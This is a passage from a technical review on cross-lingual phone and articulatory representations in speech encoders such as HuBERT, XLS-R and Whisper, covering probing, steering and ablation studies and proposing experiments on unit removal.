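Some English /b/s also had vibration before the release, with an average of about −101 ms.

The usual English /b/ and the Spanish /p/ are nearly the same sound, roughly [p], but English treats it as the voiced phoneme and Spanish as the voiceless one. Individual stops vary by more than 3 ms in voice onset time (VOT), so a cut-off between 1 and 4 ms would be useless in practice, even though it would separate the averages in both languages. A unit that measures VOT therefore can't give both phoneme boundaries by itself.

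It can if the encoder also represents the language. Let $v$ be the VOT in milliseconds, and let $\ell$ be 1 for English and −1 for Spanish. Suppose a recogniser chooses /p/ whenever this score is positive:

$$\text{score} = v - 5 - 20\,\ell$$

Suppose the boundary between /b/ and /p/ is at a voice onset time (VOT) of 25 ms in English and −15 ms in Spanish. A stop with a VOT of 3 ms is 22 ms below the English boundary, which makes it /b/, and 18 ms above the Spanish boundary, which makes it /p/. Both languages use the same VOT unit, and the language unit moves the boundary.

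The example also shows how experimenters could miss a shared unit. Suppose an encoder has a unit for the phone [p] that works identically in English and Spanish. If experimenters took their labels from pronouncing dictionaries, the unit would appear to respond to /b/ at the start of English words and to /p/ in Spanish, so it would look like two different units.

### Articulatory features in a language the encoder never heard

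In 2022, Ji and colleagues repeated their English probing experiment on Mboshi, a Bantu language, using encoders that had learned only from English. They had 4.9 hours of recordings from three speakers. The first three rows give F1 scores:

| | English, MFCC | English, HuBERT | Mboshi, MFCC | Mboshi, HuBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voicing | 0.870 | 0.921 | 0.736 | 0.923 |
| Place | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.496 | 0.786 |
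| Average of seven articulatory features | 0.637 | 0.856 | 0.656 | 0.831 |
| Phone error rate | 24.9% | 10.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |

Probes detected voicing from HuBERT's vectors as well in Mboshi as in English. Better probe scores again correlated with fewer phone errors across the four kinds of input (a correlation of magnitude 0.990). The higher error rates in Mboshi may have little to do with the encoders, since the Mboshi corpus has 68 phonemes to TIMIT's 39 and the recogniser was trained on far fewer speakers.

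The researchers trained new probes for Mboshi, so the Mboshi voicing probe could rely on entirely different directions from the English one and still score 0.923. The experiment shows that HuBERT preserves articulatory information in an unfamiliar language, which is consistent with all three meanings of sharing. Narrowing them down would require applying the English probe to Mboshi without retraining it.

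### Tongue and lip movements

*Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics* (Cho, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) came closer to comparing directions. The researchers used recordings of people who spoke with six small sensors on their lips, tongue and lower teeth. Tracking each sensor front to back and up and down gave 12 numbers at every moment, which the researchers predicted from an encoder's vectors with a linear regression.

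The predictions correlated with the measured movements at about 0.83 for an encoder trained on English and for two multilingual encoders, XLS-R and MMS. Encoders trained on Mandarin, Korean, French or Dutch also averaged above 0.8, while conventional acoustic features reached 0.66. The training language evidently matters little here. The English encoder predicted the movements of native English speakers slightly better than the Mandarin one did (by 0.019), but the two did equally well for people from Beijing and Shanghai speaking English.

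Cho and colleagues then tested whether a regression for one speaker uses the same directions as a regression for another. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the regressions for speakers A and B, both reading from layer 17 of XLS-R. A further linear map $g$ corrects for differences in anatomy and sensor position. The transfer score is

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(g(f_A(x)),\; f_B(x)\big)$$

where $x$ comes from speaker B's recordings. The map $g$ receives only the 12 numbers that $f_A$ produces. If speaker A's directions missed what speaker B's directions pick up, no choice of $g$ could recover it.

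Within each group of speakers, the average score was near or above 0.85. Transfer from Italian speakers to native English speakers worked better than transfer within groups, and the map mostly connected each sensor with itself, such as tongue tip with tongue tip. Transfer from English to Mandarin was generally weaker, though less so when the English speakers came from China.

This is reasonably good evidence that XLS-R uses shared directions for tongue and lip positions. The cross-language evidence is limited, though, because the transfer test included only two Italian and two Mandarin speakers, compared with 48 English speakers. The sensors also didn't record the vocal folds, so the results don't resolve the question about voicing. Tongue position is also a physical quantity, like VOT, so two languages can share a direction for it and still have phoneme boundaries in different places.

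### One recogniser for four languages

A more recent system predicts articulatory features directly, including voicing. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Phonological Feature Recognition with Self-Supervised Speech Models*, built PhonoQ-2.0 on top of a version of XLSR-53 that already recognised phonemes. They trained its output layers on 52 to 56 hours each of English, German, Spanish and Czech, then tested it on three other languages. These are some of the F1 scores, in percent:

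| Language | Voicing | Place | Manner | Vowel height and backness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (in training) | 96.1 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Spanish (in training) | 97.7 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| French | 92.9 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| Italian | 92.8 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 94.4 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 55.9 |

Voicing transferred much better than place or manner. But French, Italian and Russian all resemble Spanish in having /b/s with vocal fold vibration before the release, so the training data already contained the right kind of voicing boundary. Thai would be a harder test. XLSR-53 had also learned from recordings in French, Italian and Russian, so these languages were new only to the output layers.

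The scores for English and Spanish show that one recogniser can classify voicing well in both languages, but not how it does so. Two of PhonoQ-2.0's output layers use self-attention, so they can infer the language from the surrounding speech and adjust the voicing boundary themselves. Stops at the start of words are also a small part of the test, so a recogniser could get many of them wrong and still score above 95%. It is unclear how much the encoder adapted, because the paper describes all 24 encoder layers as frozen but also lists a learning rate for the encoder.

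Hernandez and colleagues compared PhonoQ-2.0 with a recogniser that first predicts phonemes and then looks up their articulatory features. On the three new languages, PhonoQ-2.0 had an average F1 of 73.6%, compared with 66.9% for the phoneme recogniser. They suggest that articulatory features help a system cope with unfamiliar phonemes. However, PhonoQ-2.0 had a larger lead on the training languages (91.3% against 82.5%), so its score fell slightly more when the language changed. The comparison is a bit unfair to PhonoQ-2.0 because the phoneme recogniser had additional French and Russian training data.

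Part of PhonoQ-2.0's lead may also come from timing. On Spanish, the phoneme recogniser had a PER of 3.5% but an F1 of 85.7%. So few wrong phonemes probably wouldn't lower F1 by 14 points unless many of them were in rare classes. More likely, the phoneme recogniser often placed the right phoneme slightly too early or too late, while PhonoQ-2.0 learned from labels for every frame.

### Pronunciation and meaning in Whisper

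Whisper can translate speech into English, so its encoder may represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. This makes it harder to tell whether languages share units for sounds. Earlier work used the encoder's representations to match spoken sentences with their translations, and the matches were correct up to 80% of the time for pairs such as English and French. But translations often contain words that sound alike, such as names and loanwords, so similar sounds may explain some of the matches.

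To remove these words' influence, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, paired English, French and German with Mandarin and Japanese and discarded every sentence with a proper noun. For Japanese, they also discarded sentences containing katakana, the script mostly used for loanwords. Speakers of the languages checked the rest by hand. Between 67 and 108 of the 427 sentences per language pair remained.

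To compare a recording $X$ with a recording $Y$, the researchers matched each frame with its most similar counterpart in the other recording:

$$R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_{y \in Y} x^{\top}y, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\max_{x \in X} x^{\top}y, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The order of the frames doesn't matter, so a name can match even if the two languages put it in different parts of the sentence.

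Removing the similar-sounding words noticeably reduced Whisper-large-v2's accuracy, but accuracy in the last layers stayed well above chance. Shim and colleagues conclude that the encoder aligns languages by both pronunciation and meaning. The evidence for meaning is stronger. A name such as "Goma" also indicates what a sentence is about, so removing names takes away clues to meaning as well as sound. Even if the entire drop came from pronunciation, the drop would only show that similar-sounding words have similar vectors, which is also true of a spectrogram.

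The researchers also gave Whisper's decoder the output of earlier encoder layers for seven languages with little or no training data. This lowered the character error rate in five of them. In Javanese, for example, it fell from 41.3% with the last layer to 36.1% with layer 29, and the transcript contained fewer Indonesian words and followed the Javanese pronunciation more closely. The last layers may therefore bias transcripts of an unfamiliar language towards words from a familiar one.

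Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) ran the test that Ji and colleagues left out, as a small part of a study of brain activity, *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*. They used audiobooks of *The Little Prince* in English, French and Mandarin, and averaged Whisper-large-v3's encoder vectors over each word. For each of the 19 phonemes that all three languages share, they trained a linear probe in one language to detect whether a word contains it, then applied the probe without retraining to a different part of the story in the other two languages.

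The probes transferred better from the encoder's last layer than from its first, and better between English and French than between English and Mandarin. The researchers take this as evidence that Whisper shares speech features across languages. But shared word meanings could explain some of the transfer. English and French have many related words, such as "planet" and "planète", and Whisper's last layer represents them similarly because they mean the same thing. An English probe for /p/ could then classify "planète" correctly without detecting its first sound. Applying the probes to single frames of words with unrelated meanings would rule this out.

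### How the encoder's estimate of the language changes phonemes

The voicing example needed a unit for the language as well as one for VOT. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) found such language directions and changed them in POWSM and PhoneticXeus, two multilingual phone recognisers trained on about 17,000 hours of speech.

The researchers calculated the average vector for each of 16 languages at every encoder block. The differences between 16 averages span 15 directions, which is less than 2% of the dimensions. They then took a recording in one language and replaced its values along these directions with the average values for another language $B$:

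$$h \leftarrow h - Ph + Pc_B$$

Here $h$ is the vector for a frame, $c_B$ is the average for language $B$, and $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the 15 directions. The rest of the vector stays the same. They did this in the last three of POWSM's 9 blocks and the last five of PhoneticXeus's 19, and measured the share of phonemes that the recognisers still got right:

| Change in the percentage of phonemes recognised | POWSM | PhoneticXeus |
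| --- | --- | --- |
| Phonemes that language B lacks | −78 points | −73 points |
| Phonemes that both languages have | −23 points | −18 points |
| Phonemes that language B lacks, after changing 15 random directions | −3 points | −5 to −6 points |

The recognisers also began to produce phonemes that only language B has, so the encoder's estimate of the language can override the sound in determining a phoneme.

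The same thing happens without any intervention when speakers switch languages mid-sentence. Next to French, for example, the recognisers often turned the English "r" into the French one. Yanuka and colleagues reduced the problem by 58% in PhoneticXeus and 36% in POWSM by processing the recording a second time in two-second windows and copying only the language values from those windows. The sound of the English "r" must therefore still have been present in the rest of the vector, which supports the idea of shared sound units combined with a separate language estimate.

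Moving a boundary along a shared direction explains only some of the errors. It would explain why the /z/ in English "is" often became /s/ next to Spanish, since the two sounds differ only in voicing. But the recognisers output the other language's closest phoneme in only 19% to 42% of cases, whereas they would nearly always do so if all errors were of this kind. On average, the phoneme they output was three to four times as far away in articulatory features as the closest one. The recognisers seem to have also learned correspondences between whole phonemes, perhaps through language-specific units. For example, the English and French "r" sounds are articulated very differently but play the same role in related words.

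The recognisers' training labels contributed to this, because transcriptions can give the same sound different symbols in different languages. HuBERT and WavLM were trained without such labels, so their language estimate may have much less influence on how they represent phones. Yanuka and colleagues found similar language directions in Whisper, and changing them moved the transcript towards the other language. They did not test how this affected individual phones.

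### Matching single units across languages

All these studies examine whole layers, groups of directions or trained classifiers. No arXiv paper since 2025 appears to have matched individual phone neurons or dictionary features across languages in Whisper, XLS-R or MMS. Matching individual units would be stronger evidence that languages share them, because a classifier can combine hundreds of language-specific units into one that looks shared.

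The closest evidence concerns emotion rather than phonemes. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.5% of neurons most sensitive to emotion separately in each of eight languages. For most pairs of languages, the intersection over union of the two sets was below 0.10, which the paper calls minimal overlap. But two random sets of this size would score only about 0.0025. A score of 0.10 would be about 40 times that, and would mean that each language shared 18% of its emotion neurons with the other. The rankings of neurons by sensitivity also agreed somewhat across languages, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in two of the four models and up to about 0.6 in a third.

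A version for phones could work like this:

1. Take recordings of bilingual speakers, so that a difference between languages is not a difference between voices.
2. Measure the VOT of each stop, either by hand or with a program such as *Dr.VOT* (2019), which handles negative values too. Group stops by VOT instead of by phoneme.
3. Find the most selective neurons for each group, separately in English, Spanish and Thai. For dictionary features, train a single SAE on equal amounts of all three languages, so that every feature has the same number in each.
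4. Compare the sets between languages, and also between two halves of the recordings in one language. If two halves of the English data share only 60% of their neurons, an overlap of 50% with Spanish is nearly as high as it could be.
5. Plot each unit's activation against VOT in every language.
6. Replace the language values, as Yanuka and colleagues did, and see whether the plots change.

The third step should exclude neurons that respond to which language is being spoken, because a neuron active throughout English speech would otherwise look like an English-specific unit for every phone. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) found that such neurons were concentrated in layers 4 to 10 of the speech encoder in SeamlessM4T, a translation model.

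The three meanings of sharing predict different results:

| | Activation as VOT rises | English and Spanish at the same VOT | Effect of replacing the language values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same unit for the same sound | peaks at one phone, such as [p] near 0 ms | same unit, same activation | none on the unit |
| Shared direction, different boundaries | rises or falls steadily | same activation, but different phonemes in the output | moves the boundary but not the activation |
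| Separate units for each language | depends on the language | different units | deactivates one set and activates the other |

The encoder should stay the same throughout, because even on the same English recordings, HuBERT and Whisper had few dictionary features in common.

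## Which recognition errors follow when phone units are removed

If a recogniser relies on a unit to identify [b], removing that unit should cause errors on [b]. The effect on [p], [d] and the other phones is just as informative, because a unit that is active during [b] could represent [b] itself, voicing, or something that every phone depends on.

No paper on arXiv appears to have removed phone-labelled units from a speech encoder and reported the recogniser's errors phone by phone. It is still possible to predict the results of such an experiment, and related studies show how removing units could do damage that doesn't show up in a recogniser's output.

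### Three patterns of errors

The numbers in this table are made up. A recogniser receives 100 examples each of [b], [p], [d] and [t], and each cell shows how often the recogniser outputs [b] / [p] / [d] / [t], in that order.

| Spoken phone | Nothing removed | [b] unit removed | Voicing unit removed | Generally important unit removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [b] | 94 / 2 / 2 / 2 | 22 / 38 / 38 / 2 | 58 / 38 / 2 / 2 | 76 / 8 / 8 / 8 |
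| [p] | 2 / 94 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 94 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 94 / 2 / 2 | 8 / 76 / 8 / 8 |
| [d] | 2 / 2 / 94 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 94 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 58 / 38 | 8 / 8 / 76 / 8 |
| [t] | 2 / 2 / 2 / 94 | 2 / 2 / 2 / 94 | 2 / 2 / 2 / 94 | 8 / 8 / 8 / 76 |
| Overall error rate | 6% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Removing the [b] unit harms only [b], which the recogniser confuses with the two phones most like it. Removing the voicing unit turns [b] into [p] and [d] into [t], and would also turn [g] into [k]. Removing a unit important for some other reason, such as regulating the scale of the vectors, raises errors on every phone without a clear pattern.

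The overall error rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. In running speech, it would barely rise in the first case. If 2% of the phones are [b], getting every [b] wrong adds at most two percentage points to the substitution error rate.

One way to measure how specific the damage is would be to compare the target phone with the rest:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta E_{\text{target}} - \text{mean}(\Delta E_{\text{other phones}})$$

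Here $\Delta E$ is the rise in a phone's error rate, in percentage points. With [b] as the target, the score is 72 for the [b] unit, 24 for the voicing unit and 0 for the generally important unit. A [b] unit with a weak effect could also score 24, so the experimenter still has to check which phones replace which.

### How the replacement value changes the errors

Removing a unit means replacing its value, and replacing it with zero can cause the opposite errors from replacing it with its average. Suppose a voicing unit is 1 on voiced frames and 0 on voiceless ones, and the recogniser treats a sound as voiced when the unit is above 0.5. Setting the unit to zero causes [b], [d] and [g] to be recognised as [p], [t] and [k]. If 60% of the frames are voiced, the unit's average is 0.6, and setting it to that value causes [p], [t] and [k] to be recognised as [b], [d] and [g].

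Both results are evidence for a voicing unit, because the recogniser no longer distinguishes voiced from voiceless stops but still distinguishes place and manner. An experimenter who expected only the first result could wrongly conclude from the second that the unit has nothing to do with [b], so it is worth running the experiment with both values.

### Random sets, activity and set size

A drop in accuracy after removing 20 units doesn't mean much unless the experimenter also measures what happens when 20 others are removed instead. The comparison units should be about as active as the original ones. If the [m] neurons have an average value of 2 and random neurons have an average of 0.1, setting the [m] neurons to zero changes the layer's output far more, assuming their output weights are similar in size. The [m] neurons could then look important just because their activations are large.

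To choose class-specific neurons in a general audio model, Kawamura and colleagues first kept those that responded to few classes, then selected the ones most often active for a class. They removed a neuron by setting its output to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. The 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech were only 0.06% of the model's 36,864 neurons, yet removing them had a visible effect. Some of the difference from removing random neurons could come from how active the chosen neurons were, because the random sets apparently matched them in size but not in activity.

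Their music experiment gives another reason to look at every class. Silencing the neurons shared by classical and jazz improved the classification of country and pop, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. The researchers suggest that the model had relied too much on the classical and jazz neurons and so misclassified other music. Similarly, if a recogniser sometimes mistakes [p] for [b], removing the [b] unit may improve recognition of [p]. The made-up table leaves out this effect.

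A set of neurons for another phone, chosen by the same rule, would be a better control than a random set. Removing the [m] neurons should harm recognition of [m] more than [s], and removing the [s] neurons should do the opposite. The MelHuBERT experiment that erased male and female neurons was convincing because it used this crossed design.

The number of removed units also matters. Removing five [m] neurons may do nothing if others carry the same information, and removing 500 may damage every phone. In between, there may be a range where errors on [m] rise well before errors on other phones. An experimenter who tests only one size could easily miss this range, so the number removed should grow in steps and be the same for each phone at every step. Erasing the letter "A" from HuBERT required removing at least 160 dictionary features, so the first few steps may show no damage.

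### What an encoder restores when the sound is missing

Successfully removing a phone unit may still not cause errors, because the recogniser can infer the missing phone from the surrounding sounds. Similarly, when a cough or burst of noise replaces a speech sound, people often hear the word as complete, an illusion called the phonemic restoration effect. If silence replaces the sound instead, they usually notice the gap.

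*Under the Hood* (Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen, 2025) tested whether speech encoders restore missing sounds too, using a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on English transcripts and the encoder of Whisper large-v3. The recordings were of 60 words and 60 pseudowords, which sound like English but have no meaning. The last syllable of each began with [m], [n], [l] or English "r". Every word had a matching pseudoword with the same stress pattern and last two syllables, such as "taxonomy" and "nastonomy".

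The researchers altered the target sound in four ways:

- They added noise of the same intensity and left the sound in place.
- They replaced the sound and its traces in the neighbouring sounds with noise.
- They replaced the same wide stretch with silence.
- They replaced only the sound itself with silence, leaving the traces in its neighbours.

They then averaged the encoder's vectors over the target sound and applied three probes, which they had trained on TIMIT to identify place, manner and voicing. These are the numbers of sounds, out of 60, for which all three probes were right in each model's best layer:

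| Recording | wav2vec 2.0, words | wav2vec 2.0, pseudowords | Whisper, words | Whisper, pseudowords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Noise added | 51 | 42 | 54 | 55 |
| Narrow silent gap | 53 | 48 | 38 | 42 |
| Wide silent gap | 37 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Wide noisy gap | 21 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

When a narrow silent gap replaced a sound, wav2vec 2.0's vectors still contained all three properties of that sound in 53 of the 60 words. An encoder can therefore often rebuild a phone it never received if the neighbouring sounds contain traces of it. Later layers might also rebuild a phone after its units are removed from one layer.

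However, some of the apparent restoration may be a default to [n]. With the wide silent gap, Whisper's probes correctly labelled all 34 [n]s across words and pseudowords, but they also labelled 19 of the other 86 sounds as [n] and got only 15 of those 86 right. Labelling every sound as [n] would score 17 out of 60 in each set, not far below Whisper's 25 and 24. Gessinger and colleagues note that [n] is the most frequent consonant in conversational English and one of the most frequent in TIMIT, so the preference could come from the encoder or from the probes.

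The evidence for real restoration is better in wav2vec 2.0. Excluding [n], probes of its encoder identified 21 of 43 sounds in words with a wide silent gap, but only 7 of 43 in pseudowords. The syllables next to the gap were the same in both, so the encoder probably used what it had learned about the whole word. Across all conditions, place and manner of articulation were significantly easier to decode in words than in pseudowords for wav2vec 2.0, but not for Whisper. The researchers suggest this is because Whisper outputs pieces of words, many of which also occur in pseudowords, while this wav2vec 2.0 model outputs single letters and learns where words end.

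Unlike human listeners, both encoders did worse with noise in the gap than with silence. Most errors in the noisy gap were fricatives (74% for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper), so the encoders seem to have processed the noise as a hissing speech sound. Silence more often led to plosives, which begin with a nearly silent closure.

The errors also show that an encoder can lose a sound's manner of articulation and mostly keep its place. When noise replaced the 13 [m]s in real words, wav2vec 2.0's probes identified only one correctly. But they classified 11 as made at the lips, compared with only one of the 32 [n]s and [l]s. The articulatory account predicts this kind of error, although the researchers changed the sound and not the encoder's units.

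In pseudowords, the probes again classified 11 of the 13 [m]s as labial, but they also classified 10 of the 15 "r" sounds as labial, mostly as [f]. Some of the [m]s may therefore have been classified as labial only because [f] is a common answer for noise. An ablation study would also have to check for default answers. If removing a unit turns both [m] and [s] into [f], the errors on [m] don't show that the encoder has kept [m]'s place of articulation.

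In both models, probe accuracy rose from early to late layers, which suggests that restoration builds up gradually. Gessinger and colleagues recommend scoring the transcripts as a next step. They didn't do so themselves, so it is unclear how often the missing sound appeared in them. For wav2vec 2.0 at least, an ablation study could use pseudowords to reduce how much familiar words help the recogniser.

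### When disrupting the encoder corrects an error

Context can also override a sound that is clearly present. For *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) made 700 synthetic recordings, each with one unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them.

The researchers then disrupted parts of the model while it processed these recordings. For a component with output $a$, they used

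$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

where $a_{\text{noise}}$ is the output of the same component when the input is white noise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the disruption. Disrupting parts of the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, or 85%. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the preference for the expected word is already present in the encoder and does not come only from the decoder.

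The 85% probably overstates how strongly any single part of the encoder affects these errors. The researchers tried all the components and seem to have counted an error as corrected if any disruption brought back the spoken word. Each of the 32 layers has a self-attention part and a feed-forward part, so every error had at least 64 chances to be corrected. If each disruption had an independent 3% chance of correcting an error, 86% of the errors would be corrected at least once. The disruptions were not independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows why the study would need a control. It would also help to know how often the same disruptions introduced errors into the other 547 recordings.

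Removing the units for one phone could lower the error rate for another. If a speaker said "lice" where "rice" was expected, Whisper might write "rice". If it wrote "lice" after an experimenter removed [r] units, [l] would appear to improve. The change might come from the loss of [r] or from a weaker preference for the expected word. Sentences in which both words are equally plausible would help separate the two effects.

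### Word identity after subtracting the phoneme

A recogniser could also recover a phone from the word's identity, if the encoder represents words separately from their sounds. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tested whether words could still be decoded from the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 after subtracting phoneme information. They used LibriSpeech recordings with aligned labels.

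Their method is a regression that predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme label alone. The prediction is approximately the average vector for that phoneme, and subtracting it gives the residual:

$$h_{\text{residual}} = h - \hat h(\text{phoneme})$$

If the average [m] vector is (2, 1) and a particular [m] frame is (2.3, 0.8), the residual is (0.3, −0.2). After this subtraction, every phoneme has an average of about zero, so a linear probe should find it hard to distinguish them. These are the accuracies of a probe for phonemes:

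| Layer | HuBERT, before | HuBERT, after | wav2vec 2.0, before | wav2vec 2.0, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last convolution layer | 46% | 78% | 51% | 35% |
| 4 | 77% | 29% | 81% | 28% |
| 9 | 86% | 28% | 85% | 28% |
| 12 | 87% | 36% | 74% | 51% |

The removal was incomplete even in the middle layers, where the probe still beat the 11.6% accuracy it would get by always choosing the most common phoneme. Huo and Dunbar think this is partly because they left out single-phoneme words when fitting the regression, to avoid removing whole words along with phonemes. When they included those words, probe accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

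In HuBERT's last convolution layer, subtracting each phone's average activation made phonemes much easier to read. This can happen because the correct label determines which average the method subtracts. Suppose a dimension is 0 on most frames but has occasional peaks that bring its average to 0.1 for [m] and 0.2 for [n]. Subtracting these averages leaves −0.1 on most [m] frames and −0.2 on most [n] frames, so the dimension now separates the two phones better. Using the same replacement value for every phone avoids this problem when removing phone units.

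A probe could still identify words well after the phoneme was subtracted. Before subtraction, it chose the correct word from more than 8,000 on somewhat more than 90% of frames in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting the phoneme left the pattern of accuracy across layers largely unchanged.

That result alone doesn't show that the encoder has units for words. A frame also contains traces of the surrounding phones, in separate directions according to Choi and colleagues, and the probe could combine those traces to identify the word. So Huo and Dunbar also subtracted the average for each triphone, a sequence of three phonemes. In the best layers, accuracy then dropped substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but it stayed well above the 50.3% that a probe could reach by choosing the most common word for each triphone.

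So the encoders represent more about a word than the current phoneme and its immediate neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that this extra information could be about a longer sequence of sounds, with no separate representation of the word. Either way, a recogniser might still output the "m" of "taxonomy" after losing the units for [m]. But the researchers probed the altered vectors without passing them to later layers or a recogniser, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen.

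### The closest experiments

Several studies have removed or reversed something more specific than a whole layer. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) simulated brain damage by removing units from networks trained to repeat English words, and examined the resulting errors. The networks received sequences of phoneme symbols as input, so they never had to recognise a sound. The tests also mainly compare kinds of words, such as long and short or real and invented, rather than tracking which phoneme replaces which.

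In *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition*, Riaz, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a recogniser on WavLM with separate output parts for properties such as manner, place and voicing. Another network combines their outputs to predict phonemes. On English recordings by non-native speakers, leaving out any one part raised the phoneme error rate (PER) from 14.13% by only 0.08 to 0.44 percentage points. The remaining parts seem able to supply most of the missing information. But the researchers trained each part with articulatory labels, so the result doesn't show whether WavLM has such units of its own.

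For voicing, an example in *[b] = [d]* comes closest to the predicted change, although the change was in a vocoder's output rather than a recogniser's. When Choi and colleagues subtracted the voicing direction from a [b] and resynthesised it, the voice onset time (VOT) rose, as it would for an English /p/. Adding a lot of the direction made the VOT negative.

Lin and colleagues already had most of what the missing experiment needs. They could erase the neurons for one phone at a time in their MelHuBERT fine-tuned to recognise phones, as they did for speaker gender, and measure how much recognition of each of the 39 phones suffers. The results would form a 39-by-39 table. The neurons erased for [m] would have to include those also active for [n], so that the test doesn't leave out any unit for nasality.

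If MelHuBERT mainly uses phone units, erasing a phone's neurons should mostly harm that same phone, which would concentrate the damage on the table's diagonal. If it uses articulatory units, the damage should form blocks, because erasing the neurons for [m] would also harm [n], which is also nasal, and [b], which has the same place of articulation.
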